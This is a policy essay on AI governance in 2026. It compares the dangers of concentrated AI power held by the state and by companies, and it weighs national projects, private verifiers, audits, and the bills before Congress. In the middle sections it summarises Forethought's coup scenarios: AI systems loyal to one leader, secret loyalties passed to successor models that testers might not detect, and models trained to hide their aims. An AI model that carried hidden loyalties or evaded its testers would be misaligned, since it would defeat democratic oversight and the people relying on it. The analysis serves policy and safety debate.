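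Competence can also make a government more dangerous, since a skilled agency under a bad president could do worse than a clumsy one that bans harmless models. Governments often have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out. This shortage has protected people from some bad laws, and AI could remove that protection. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce minor laws against every political opponent. However, that danger comes from officials using AI, and a safety-testing office adds little to it.

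Officials have better incentives than developers on safety, because they don't lose sales when they delay a release and voters may punish them for a disaster. On speech, companies have the better incentives. A president benefits if a model refuses to discuss his failures, but the developer will annoy its customers.

Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens do the work and pay the taxes. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that this reason would weaken if machines did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes. Oil states show the risk, because a government funded by oil revenue can ignore its people. A government funded mostly by AI companies would also depend heavily on a few of them, so this is an argument against trusting either the government or the companies much.

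### Secrecy

Companies hide a great deal, but the US government has been more secretive about AI in 2026. Americans can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but requests for the White House's AI framework have revealed very little. The act doesn't cover companies, yet Anthropic published detailed test results when it announced its Mythos model.

The law also protects government secrets more strongly than company secrets. An official who leaks classified information can go to prison, while an engineer who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks a lawsuit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. No equivalent law requires the NSA to tell the public how it uses AI.

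Secrecy is partly a matter of choice, though, since Britain's AI Security Institute publishes many of its findings.

### What people can undo

Wrongly banning a single model does less lasting damage than wrongly releasing one, because officials can lift a ban, as they did within three weeks for Fable 5, but no company can recall published weights.

The comparison looks different for lasting control over people. Customers can abandon a bad company, and competitors can ruin it, but a dictatorship can survive for generations. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always needed generals and senior officials, and chief executives have needed boards and managers, any of whom might turn on them. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the person at the top, both governments and companies would lose one of the oldest ways of ending bad rule.

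### How AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this fear in the Forethought report. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and a commander later testified that he did not carry out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours, 190 members had voted to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. If the soldiers had been machines that obeyed only the president, they might have emptied the chamber before the vote.

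Loyalty to one leader is the first of three mechanisms that Forethought describes, and it suits a head of state best. A president already commands the armed forces and can argue that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief. The designers might tell the system to obey both the law and the president without saying which comes first, and in a crisis the army might deploy the system before anyone had settled the question. A company head could openly replace staff with loyal AI more easily than a president could, but would gain control only of the company.

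The head of an AI company is well placed to build hidden loyalty into AI systems. An executive could order loyal AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive too, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. If the army later bought drones that ran on these models, the executive could take control of the drones. Government testers might miss the hidden loyalty, particularly if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs. Forethought notes that researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 it considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

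A president or a company head could reserve the most powerful AI for a few people and use it to plan a political campaign, find loopholes in the constitution or hack into an army's autonomous weapons. The president could justify this exclusive access on grounds of national security, and the company head on grounds of safety.

| Mechanism | Head of state | Company head | What each needs from the other |
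|---|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Best placed, as commander of the armed forces | Can do it only inside the company | The president needs a developer willing to train the systems this way |
| Hidden loyalties | Would first need control of a developer | Best placed | The executive needs the army or government to buy the systems |
| Exclusive access | Possible | Possible, with a long lead over rivals | The president needs a developer to hand over the model; the executive may need nothing |

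Most of these plots need both the government and a developer to take part, at least unwittingly, so a developer could obstruct a president by refusing to cooperate. Forethought recommends writing limits into government contracts, partly because a government can't alter a supplier's terms on its own. But the Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a government can go to another supplier.

A company head could avoid needing the government mainly by building an army in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own workforce, becomes enormously rich and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones. This would require AI and robotics far beyond what anyone has demonstrated, and officials would have to fail to notice very large factories.

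A head of state therefore has a shorter route to a coup, since he already has the soldiers and needs only to make them unable to refuse orders. Forethought doesn't put a probability on either danger, and the mechanisms it describes assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. No army has yet replaced its soldiers with autonomous machines. These scenarios are reasons to take precautions now, but they don't establish how likely a coup is.

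Only an expert outside the company is likely to catch a hidden loyalty in an AI system, so a government without its own testers would have to trust that the weapons it bought had none. But if the government kept the most capable models in one office that answered to the president, the executive would have exclusive access to them. Forethought therefore wants technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

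### One government-led project

Some people would go much further than oversight and merge the leading developers into a single national project, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". A merger would replace the roughly four US companies at or near the frontier with a single developer.

Federal policy hasn't gone that far. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, brings together 15 agencies, national laboratories and companies to use AI in science, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The companies still own their models. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. One difference is that the Manhattan Project had no commercial product to take over,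 while a national AI project would take over products that more than a billion people use.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the arguments for merging AI developers into one project. American developers would no longer race each other, but China might speed up in response, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it hard to slow down. Thieves would have fewer computer systems to attack, and the government would help defend them, but a single project would be a more tempting target. Forethought couldn't say whether a merger would make racing or security better or worse overall.

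Forethought was more confident about power. A single project would have no rival with the skill to expose its misconduct and no commercial reason to share its best models. It would also work closely with the president. Its founders could write rules to reduce these problems, such as letting several companies sell access to its models. But officials can repeal rules that become inconvenient, so rules are a weaker check than competitors who could take a company's business. Forethought concluded that merging was probably a mistake, but stressed its uncertainty.

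The best argument for a single project is safety. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that deliberately makes only the case against such a project, still acknowledges that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks private projects, a national project and a joint project by the United States and its allies from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven qualities. He ranks the national project best on security but worst on peacefulness, avoiding an arms race and resistance to misuse, which for him includes using AI to undermine democracy. He ranks the private projects as the most feasible but the least legitimate, safe and secure. Belfield doesn't add up his rankings, but private and national development would tie at 16 points each, and the allied project would have the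 best total, 10. The tie depends on treating all seven qualities as equally important, and someone who cares mainly about democracy would put the national project last.

A merged project might also serve its largest company more than the public. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour its interests, so it gains power without staging a coup.

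Proposals for public ownership differ in how much control they would give the government. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a milder plan in June. A one-time tax would take half the stock of the largest AI companies and put it in a public fund under an independent commission (Cappelletti 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion, so a yearly payment of 5% would come to about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American.

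Bernie Sanders's plan for government ownership of AI companies would spread the gains from AI while the companies went on competing. Its commission could also block decisions that hurt the public, according to McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. But the commission would then have a financial interest in the companies it oversees. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason to keep these companies from ever failing. Stigler would probably have agreed, because a government that owns half of OpenAI gains from keeping OpenAI's competitors small.

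Some people on the right also support public ownership. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists and now welcome federal stakes in private companies. Adam Thierer opposes both the left's and the right's versions in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, and says that every major technological revolution brings calls for sweeping political control.

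Merging the developers under government control would be the most dangerous of these proposals, because it would remove the obstacles that a would-be dictator faces in Forethought's scenarios. A president who wanted loyal AI systems would no longer need to find a willing company, and an executive seeking hidden influence over the army would no longer face rivals whose models might detect it. In Pettit's terms, the merger would combine private power (dominium) with state power (imperium). An overseer that leaves several developers independent does not have this effect.

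### A strong state and a strong society

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. A state that is too weak leaves people at the mercy of feuds, custom and local bosses. A strong state that society can't control becomes despotic, as they think China's is. Liberty survives in the corridor between these extremes only if state and society both keep getting stronger, because whichever falls behind will soon be under the other's control.

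Their early example is Athens in the sixth century BC. The reformer Solon banned enslavement for debt, which gave the state power over rich creditors. He also let any citizen bring a prosecution on a victim's behalf, which gave ordinary people more power over how the state used its courts. Later, Athenians could vote to exile a politician who was becoming too powerful.

Acemoglu and Robinson also describe a "Paper Leviathan", a state that treats people arbitrarily but can't provide basic services. Their examples are Argentina and Colombia, but American oversight of AI in 2026 looks rather similar. Officials could ban a model overnight but had barely enough money to test one. On their theory, such a state should become more capable while courts, journalists and outside researchers gain more power to control it.

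The theory leaves it unclear whether AI developers count as part of society or as local bosses. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, it was restraining the state, as a strong society should. When an industry sends 150 lobbyists to weaken a Colorado law, it looks more like one of the powerful groups that Solon had to restrain. A company can play both roles in the same year. People will fear oversight if they see developers mainly as part of society and want it if they see them mainly as local bosses.

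Historians can use the theory to tell when a country has left the corridor, but Acemoglu and Robinson give no way to measure how close a country is to leaving it today. The states and societies they describe also had generations to adjust to each other, whereas frontier models change every few months.

### An example with invented numbers

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the arguments fit together. Suppose that over ten years a country faces a 4% risk of grave abuse by AI companies and a 3% risk of grave abuse by the state, and that people judge the state's abuse twice as harmful. The expected harm is 4 + (3 × 2) = 10 points.

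Oversight halves the private risk to 2%, but it adds one percentage point to the state risk because a bad government might misuse the new powers. The country gains 2 points from safer companies and loses 1 × 2 = 2 points from a more dangerous state, so oversight makes no difference overall. If the same statute also limits the old, undefined powers, such as export letters, and this takes one percentage point off the state risk, the loss disappears and the country gains 2 points.

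| Policy (invented numbers) | Private risk | State risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 4% | 3% | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Add oversight, keep the old powers | 2% | 4% | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Add oversight, limit the old powers | 2% | 3% | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Limit the old powers, add no oversight | 4% | 2% | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Add testers who can't block anything | 3% | 3.1% | 3 + 6.2 = 9.2 |

In this example, limiting the old powers without adding oversight works just as well, because the whole improvement comes from the limits. A libertarian could fairly ask why Congress shouldn't pass the limits alone. The likely answer is political. Congress gave back most of the emergency powers it limited in 1977. Security officials would probably give up a vague power more readily in exchange for a defined one, though that is a guess.

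In general, oversight reduces expected harm when

*p* × *r* > *h* × (*s* − *u*)

Here *p* is the private risk, *r* is the share of it that oversight removes, *h* is how many times worse state abuse is than private abuse, *s* is the state risk that oversight adds, and *u* is the state risk that the statute removes. Without the limits on old powers, both sides equal 2, with 4 × 0.5 on the left and 2 × (1 − 0) on the right.

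At that balance, a 10% change in any of *p*, *r*, *h* or *s* shifts the result by the same amount. But *s* − *u*, the net change in state risk, matters most because it can fall to zero or below. At zero, *h* no longer affects the answer, so even someone who thinks state abuse is a hundred times worse than private abuse should accept oversight. Legislators also have more control over *s* − *u* than over the other numbers, since they decide what the new law allows and which old powers it replaces.

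The 2026 export ban shows that undefined powers already create a risk that a statute could remove, though the 1977 precedent suggests that Congress may remove little of it. The appeals court's deference to the Pentagon in September suggests that *s* could be large if a new law gave officials clear authority over models, but the Supreme Court's tariff ruling suggests that courts do sometimes enforce limits. The evidence on *r* is much thinner, because the EU's AI Office has only just begun to enforce its rules.

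The formula treats the two risks as separate, but they may be linked. A disaster caused by a company could frighten the public into accepting emergency powers, as Higgs would expect. Suppose one private disaster in four led to state abuse. Cutting the private risk by 2 percentage points would then also cut the state risk by half a percentage point, avoiding 1 more point of harm. Oversight that left total harm unchanged under the original formula would now reduce it.

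### The case for each ranking

The best case that state power is worse starts with history. The governments of Stalin and Mao killed millions of their own citizens, and no technology company has done anything comparable. A government can also take over a company and use its models, and the reverse is rarely possible. Someone who accepts this can still worry about companies while thinking that a government with no remaining limits is the worst outcome for a society.

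The best argument that private power is worse applies to dangerous releases in working democracies. Elections, courts and a constitution restrain the government there, though imperfectly, but nothing similar restrains a developer before a release. If a company publishes a model that helps someone start a pandemic, no later election can correct the mistake, and many of those killed would be in countries that had no say over the company.

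Both arguments are strong because they concern different dangers and different governments, which is the main reason to doubt that either kind of power is worse in general. The Congo Free State is hard to fit into any such ranking. From 1885, King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as his personal property, separate from the Belgian state, and he and private companies ran it for rubber and ivory. Millions of people died. After an international outcry, the Belgian parliament took over the territory in 1908. Colonial rule remained harsh, but the worst abuses eased. It hardly matters whether Leopold's rule counts as private or public power, because nobody in the Congo could stop him and nobody in Belgium did for more than twenty years.

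Which concentration of power is worse depends on the decision. Surveillance, censorship and control of autonomous weapons are more dangerous in government hands, because they work best when backed by state force. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous as a private decision, because the company bears little of the harm and nobody can reverse the release. For bans on closed models, the answer depends on the country. An American company can challenge a ban before judges who sometimes rule against the president, whereas a Turkish company would have much less reason to expect a fair hearing.

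## Arrangements that give neither side full control

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that competition no longer restrained big companies, but that where a few firms dominated a market, the people who dealt with them became powerful enough to limit them. He called this countervailing power. Steelworkers formed unions that could shut down a mill. Retail chains bought so much that manufacturers had to lower their prices, and Sears at one time got its tyres from Goodyear at 29 to 40% below the market price.

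Galbraith thought government could often do more by helping the weaker side organise than by giving orders to the stronger one. Congress did this in 1935, when it gave American workers a legal right to bargain collectively. In 1954 Stigler questioned why two powerful sides would fight for the public's benefit when they could share the gains between them. Countervailing power also grows out of an existing relationship, so someone else would have to build it for a hospital that has never dealt with an AI developer. Recent proposals differ over who should do this and who should make the final decision on whether a model goes on sale.

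### Knowledge without a veto

One approach would give government much more information and leave the decision with the developer. In *Radical Optionality*, published on 20 April 2026, Winter and Bullock want developers to report their safety test results to a federal office in confidence, and to publish whatever would not expose trade secrets or endanger the public. They want to protect employees who warn officials of a serious danger, even when their employer has broken no law. They also want government to hire more experts than today's rules require, and perhaps to keep a reserve of private specialists to call up in an emergency. They expect reporting to be a small burden on companies. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never put into force, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months.

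Winter and Bullock make the radical proposal that governments should spend almost without limit, because AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they argue, the other 5% would justify the cost many times over. But this calculation leaves out the harm a measure might do. A sceptic could add a 5% chance of lasting abuse and get an equally enormous loss. The argument therefore works only for measures that officials could hardly abuse.

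Winter and Bullock address that worry. They concede that regulators with new powers may start seeing problems that don't exist, and admit they can't promise that nobody will misuse those powers. They answer that deliberately weakening regulators is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation, and that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies instead. Relying on the White House looked better in April than in June, when the administration itself imposed the export ban on Anthropic. White House supervision is no safeguard when the White House wants the powers used. Congress is a more plausible supervisor, though it has been passive so far.

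They concede more to the fear that a government would use its capacity to punish opponents and entrench itself, so they left wider emergency powers, such as a stronger Defense Production Act, out of their recommendations. They see no clean solution, because cutting off a supplier, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic, looks like an abuse when officials do it to win a contract dispute but may be what the country needs in a real emergency. They suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. They also argue that skill at testing models adds more to a government's ability to protect people than to its ability to threaten them. This is true of chemistry tests but less true of hacking tests.

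Their plan goes beyond knowledge in one respect, because it would have an agency, not the legislature, define which models count as frontier models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have revised the threshold fairly quickly, while the legislature would have needed a new bill. But an agency with that power could also write the definition to cover a company that officials dislike.

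### Private verifiers with a government licence

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also proposes keeping much of the judgment outside government. Government would license several competing private bodies to check whether developers meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers did with its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

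*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a stricter system than Ball's because developers could not opt out. Government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and requires every developer to buy the services of a licensed private regulator, which chooses the methods.

Suppose a developer has finished a model with strong hacking skills. Under Ball's plan, the developer chooses a licensed verifier, which examines the whole company because individual models change almost weekly. The verifier's testers try to make the model attack hospital software and succeed in one of every five attempts, so they ask for stronger safeguards. The developer can make the changes, look for a more lenient verifier, or release the model without certification.

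Suppose a developer joins the scheme and makes the changes, and a year later criminals use its model against a hospital. The hospital will lose its lawsuit unless it can show that the developer was at least grossly negligent. If the developer had never joined, the hospital would have needed to prove only ordinary negligence. The hospital therefore loses some legal protection through a bargain it had no say in. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the developer could not have operated without a licensed regulator, and that regulator could lose its licence if harm from its clients' models exceeded the government's limit.

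Ball's plan gives the developer the final decision on release and government the final decision on who may be a verifier. The plan is more attractive to developers with more to lose. If a company's owners put the chance of a ruinous judgment at 1%, the legal protection is worth up to $8 billion to a company worth $800 billion, but at most $50 million to one worth $5 billion. Small companies that publish open weights would have the weakest reason to join.

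In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht points to another problem with the incentive. Developers will join only if they fear lawsuits, so the scheme's supporters have a reason to leave liability law unpredictable. He also doubts that executives who believe their next model will change history fear lawsuits. He was responding to SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have had the attorney general license the verifiers. A legislative committee held the bill back.

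Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that such plans take power away from the state, because the state would still have to license the verifiers, get them access to companies' systems, force companies to hand over information and withdraw certificates. Stout concludes that the plans only reorganise state oversight around new intermediaries. He would prefer clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, and perhaps checks on who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities, like the checks banks make on their customers.

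Winter and Bullock largely agree with this description but are not troubled by it. They think private governance can add to state AI capacity but can't replace it, because both plans need a skilled and well-funded government office to supervise the private regulators. Stout's point also leaves out a benefit to a company in Anthropic's position. Punishing one company would be harder to do and easier to notice, because an official with a grudge would have to act through a verifier or withdraw a licence on which several developers depend.

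### The lesson of the rating agencies

Stout and Leicht both compare the verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged home loans into securities paid Moody's and its competitors to grade them, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the grade. In 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade that year. Regulators had made the problem worse by writing the agencies' grades into rules on what banks and funds could hold.

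*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed reply that Ball co-authored with many others. It proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and urgent research into other ways of paying for audits. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms, would have the power to withdraw accreditation.

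These measures deal with auditors who don't want to find a problem, but willing auditors may still be unable to find one. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they justify. Only the highest rank would rule out serious deception by the company, and they say the top two ranks aren't feasible yet.

Hadfield and Clark propose that government judge private regulators by their results. This could work for driverless cars, because officials can count crashes per million miles and shut down a bad regulator. It would work badly for engineered pandemics, because a careless regulator might go for years without a disaster, and officials might not discover the carelessness until one happened. For the most serious risks, officials would have to judge the regulators' methods, which would require the same kinds of chemists and security researchers as testing the models.

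### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each asked for a stronger federal role, but they disagreed about whether anyone outside the developer should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not forbid the release, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal would also indirectly restrain developers by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation.

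Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows its title from OpenAI's document, points out that the requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up. Hypothetically, if five developers each released six major models a year, CAISI would have 30 to evaluate. A team that needed six weeks for each could finish about eight a year, so two teams would evaluate about 16, and the other 14 could go on sale untested. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by holding down CAISI's budget.

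OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan also worries that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, developers would for a time face neither state rules nor effective federal ones.

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint and two days before the export ban. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A federal agency could act against a model on four grounds:

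- The developer did not complete and publish its risk reports or independent evaluation.
- The verifier was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The verifier had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the verifier's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency, including one that would require it to sue instead of issuing orders. A judge would then make the final decision, although the agency might impose a temporary measure when a catastrophe was imminent.

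Another option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the danger. This would protect a company from a hostile official, but it would give the verifier great power to block action by doing nothing. If the verifier missed a danger that the agency's own testers had found, the agency could act only by showing that the verifier was unfit or had lacked time or access. Amodei compares his plan with aircraft certification, but aviation officials can ground an aircraft on their own judgment.

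### The leaked bill

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own verifiers, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. A verifier that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

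The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, D.C., according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The judge would not defer to the department or the verifiers, and would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

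| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what proof | Before which court |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Only the developer | None, since CAISI only advises | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June | A federal agency, by order or by lawsuit | One of four listed violations | A court, beforehand or on a fast appeal |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | A federal court in Washington, D.C. |

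Under the draft, officials would have had to bring their evidence of the disputed flaw in Fable 5 to a judge instead of sending a letter on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic could have challenged that evidence. The judge would probably have refused the ban if Anthropic was right about the flaw. If Sacks was right, a dangerous model might have stayed on sale while the court heard the case.

The October draft was also weaker than Anthropic's framework. In June the company had suggested licensing verifiers and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Under the draft, verifiers could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The company had also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its framework, but the draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It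 would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government's power over Anthropic than of a government too weak to control the other developers. Anthropic had good reason to fear that power after the export ban and its fight with the Pentagon, but the bill would have protected less careful developers just as well. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

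### The bills in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would move CAISI out of NIST, make it a regulator that licenses verifiers and writes rules for them, and give it $100 million a year, ten times its present appropriation. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

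Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this the best federal plan so far but opposed passing it as written. The center could punish a developer that hired no auditor or shut its auditor out, but it had no clear power over one that let the auditor in and ignored the findings. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and Bullock expected courts to read that phrase as covering more than the few state laws on catastrophic risk. He would accept a federal rule that replaced only the state rules that do the same job.

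Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four other original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties, including independent audits and incident reports, would grow with the developer's size. Hashim considers the bill much stronger than Anthropic's draft because it sets standards and licensing rules for the verifiers.

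Senators considered going further. In September, their negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

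No bill has since passed that would settle who can block a model. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democratic gains in the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but she doesn't expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

### States, courts, Congress and public computers

Much of the checking in 2026 needed no new federal institution. US states make developers publish safety plans, and California is suing OpenAI. A president can't dismiss a state's attorney general, so the states are a check on both Washington and the companies. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

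Bullock notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety plan, and that officials have no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires audits, but its statute doesn't explicitly let any agency set detailed standards for the auditors, who will compete for the developers' business. Congress could also override the states' authority.

Courts can restrain the federal government quickly when a company can afford to sue. Faegre Drinker's *national policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments* reports that Anthropic won a preliminary ruling against its supply-chain label on 26 March, which was 23 days after Hegseth's decision. But that ruling covered only one of the two statutes officials had used. Judges also can't act until someone brings a case, and they mostly consider whether a decision was lawful rather than whether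 it was wise.

Congress could develop its own expertise instead of depending on agencies and lobbyists. From 1972 its Office of Technology Assessment advised committees on technical questions, and by the 1990s it cost about $20 million a year. Congress gave up this capacity in 1995, when it closed the office to save money. A new office could compare a company's account of a model with CAISI's, and the president could not tell its staff what to write.

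Public computing comes closest to what Galbraith had in mind, because government would strengthen universities and other outsiders instead of itself. The Great American AI Act would set up a national AI research resource, and SB 53 began planning for a public computing cluster in California. Britain opened a public cluster, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025. It has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, while xAI's cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 chips that year. Academics could use a machine like Isambard-AI to examine open models and check companies' claims about them, but they couldn't train a rival to the best closed models, and they would need the developer's permission to study a closed model's internals.

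### Whether a modest arrangement stays modest

Most of these arrangements build some kind of state AI capacity. They differ more in which capabilities they withhold from government and who would have to agree before government could have them.

| Arrangement | What it builds | What it withholds | How it could widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Radical Optionality* | Government testers, reporting duties, expert staff | Any present power to block | A new law, though an agency could cover more models |
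| Ball's verifiers | Private expertise and an office to license it | Any power over release | A law making certification compulsory |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulators | Private regulators that every developer must use | Officials' control over methods | Officials set stricter targets |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A large CAISI with compulsory tests | Power to block | A new law |
| Anthropic's June framework | Verifiers and an agency that can act on their findings | In one version, action on the agency's own view of the danger | Probably a new law, depending on the version |
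| Anthropic's October draft | Registered verifiers and a route to court | Standards for verifiers, deference to officials | A new law |
| Great American AI Act | A licensing office that can write rules | Clear power to enforce auditors' findings | CAISI's own rules, as far as courts allow |
| States, courts and public computers | Several weaker checks | One body with a veto | New state laws, unless Congress overrides them |

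A sceptic can reply that a later government can add any power a law withholds today. Supporters of these plans often say as much. OpenAI describes the state laws as a foundation for federal law, not its endpoint. Anthropic suggests that governments could begin with lighter powers and revisit them, and Amodei writes that much more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps soon.

The sceptic is right that an oversight office can end up with a veto that its founders never gave it. American drug regulation grew in this way. The federal law of 1906 mainly punished false labels. After a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to give officials evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs worked.

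But each step took an act of Congress after a disaster, and a frightened Congress could just as easily give a veto to a new agency. So where an agency needs a new law to widen its powers, refusing to hire testers now would leave the later agency less skilled but hardly less powerful. The sceptic's reply is much stronger against the Great American AI Act, because its center could make any rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system. Officials there could widen their own powers without asking Congress, and only a lawsuit would stop them.

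Making a law impossible to widen also has drawbacks. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, criticised Anthropic's October draft because it would have overridden state laws while creating a federal system that couldn't adapt as AI changed. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a mistake written into a federal statute may last for years.

Some government offices' powers do stay limited. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated American air crashes since 1967. It can demand evidence and publish its conclusions, but it can only recommend changes, and Congress has never let it ground an aircraft. Its record is the best evidence that a government can maintain an expert agency without giving it the power to issue orders. However, the board has always worked alongside the Federal Aviation Administration, which has that power. CAISI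 has no such counterpart, so after an AI disaster Congress would be much more likely to let CAISI issue orders itself.
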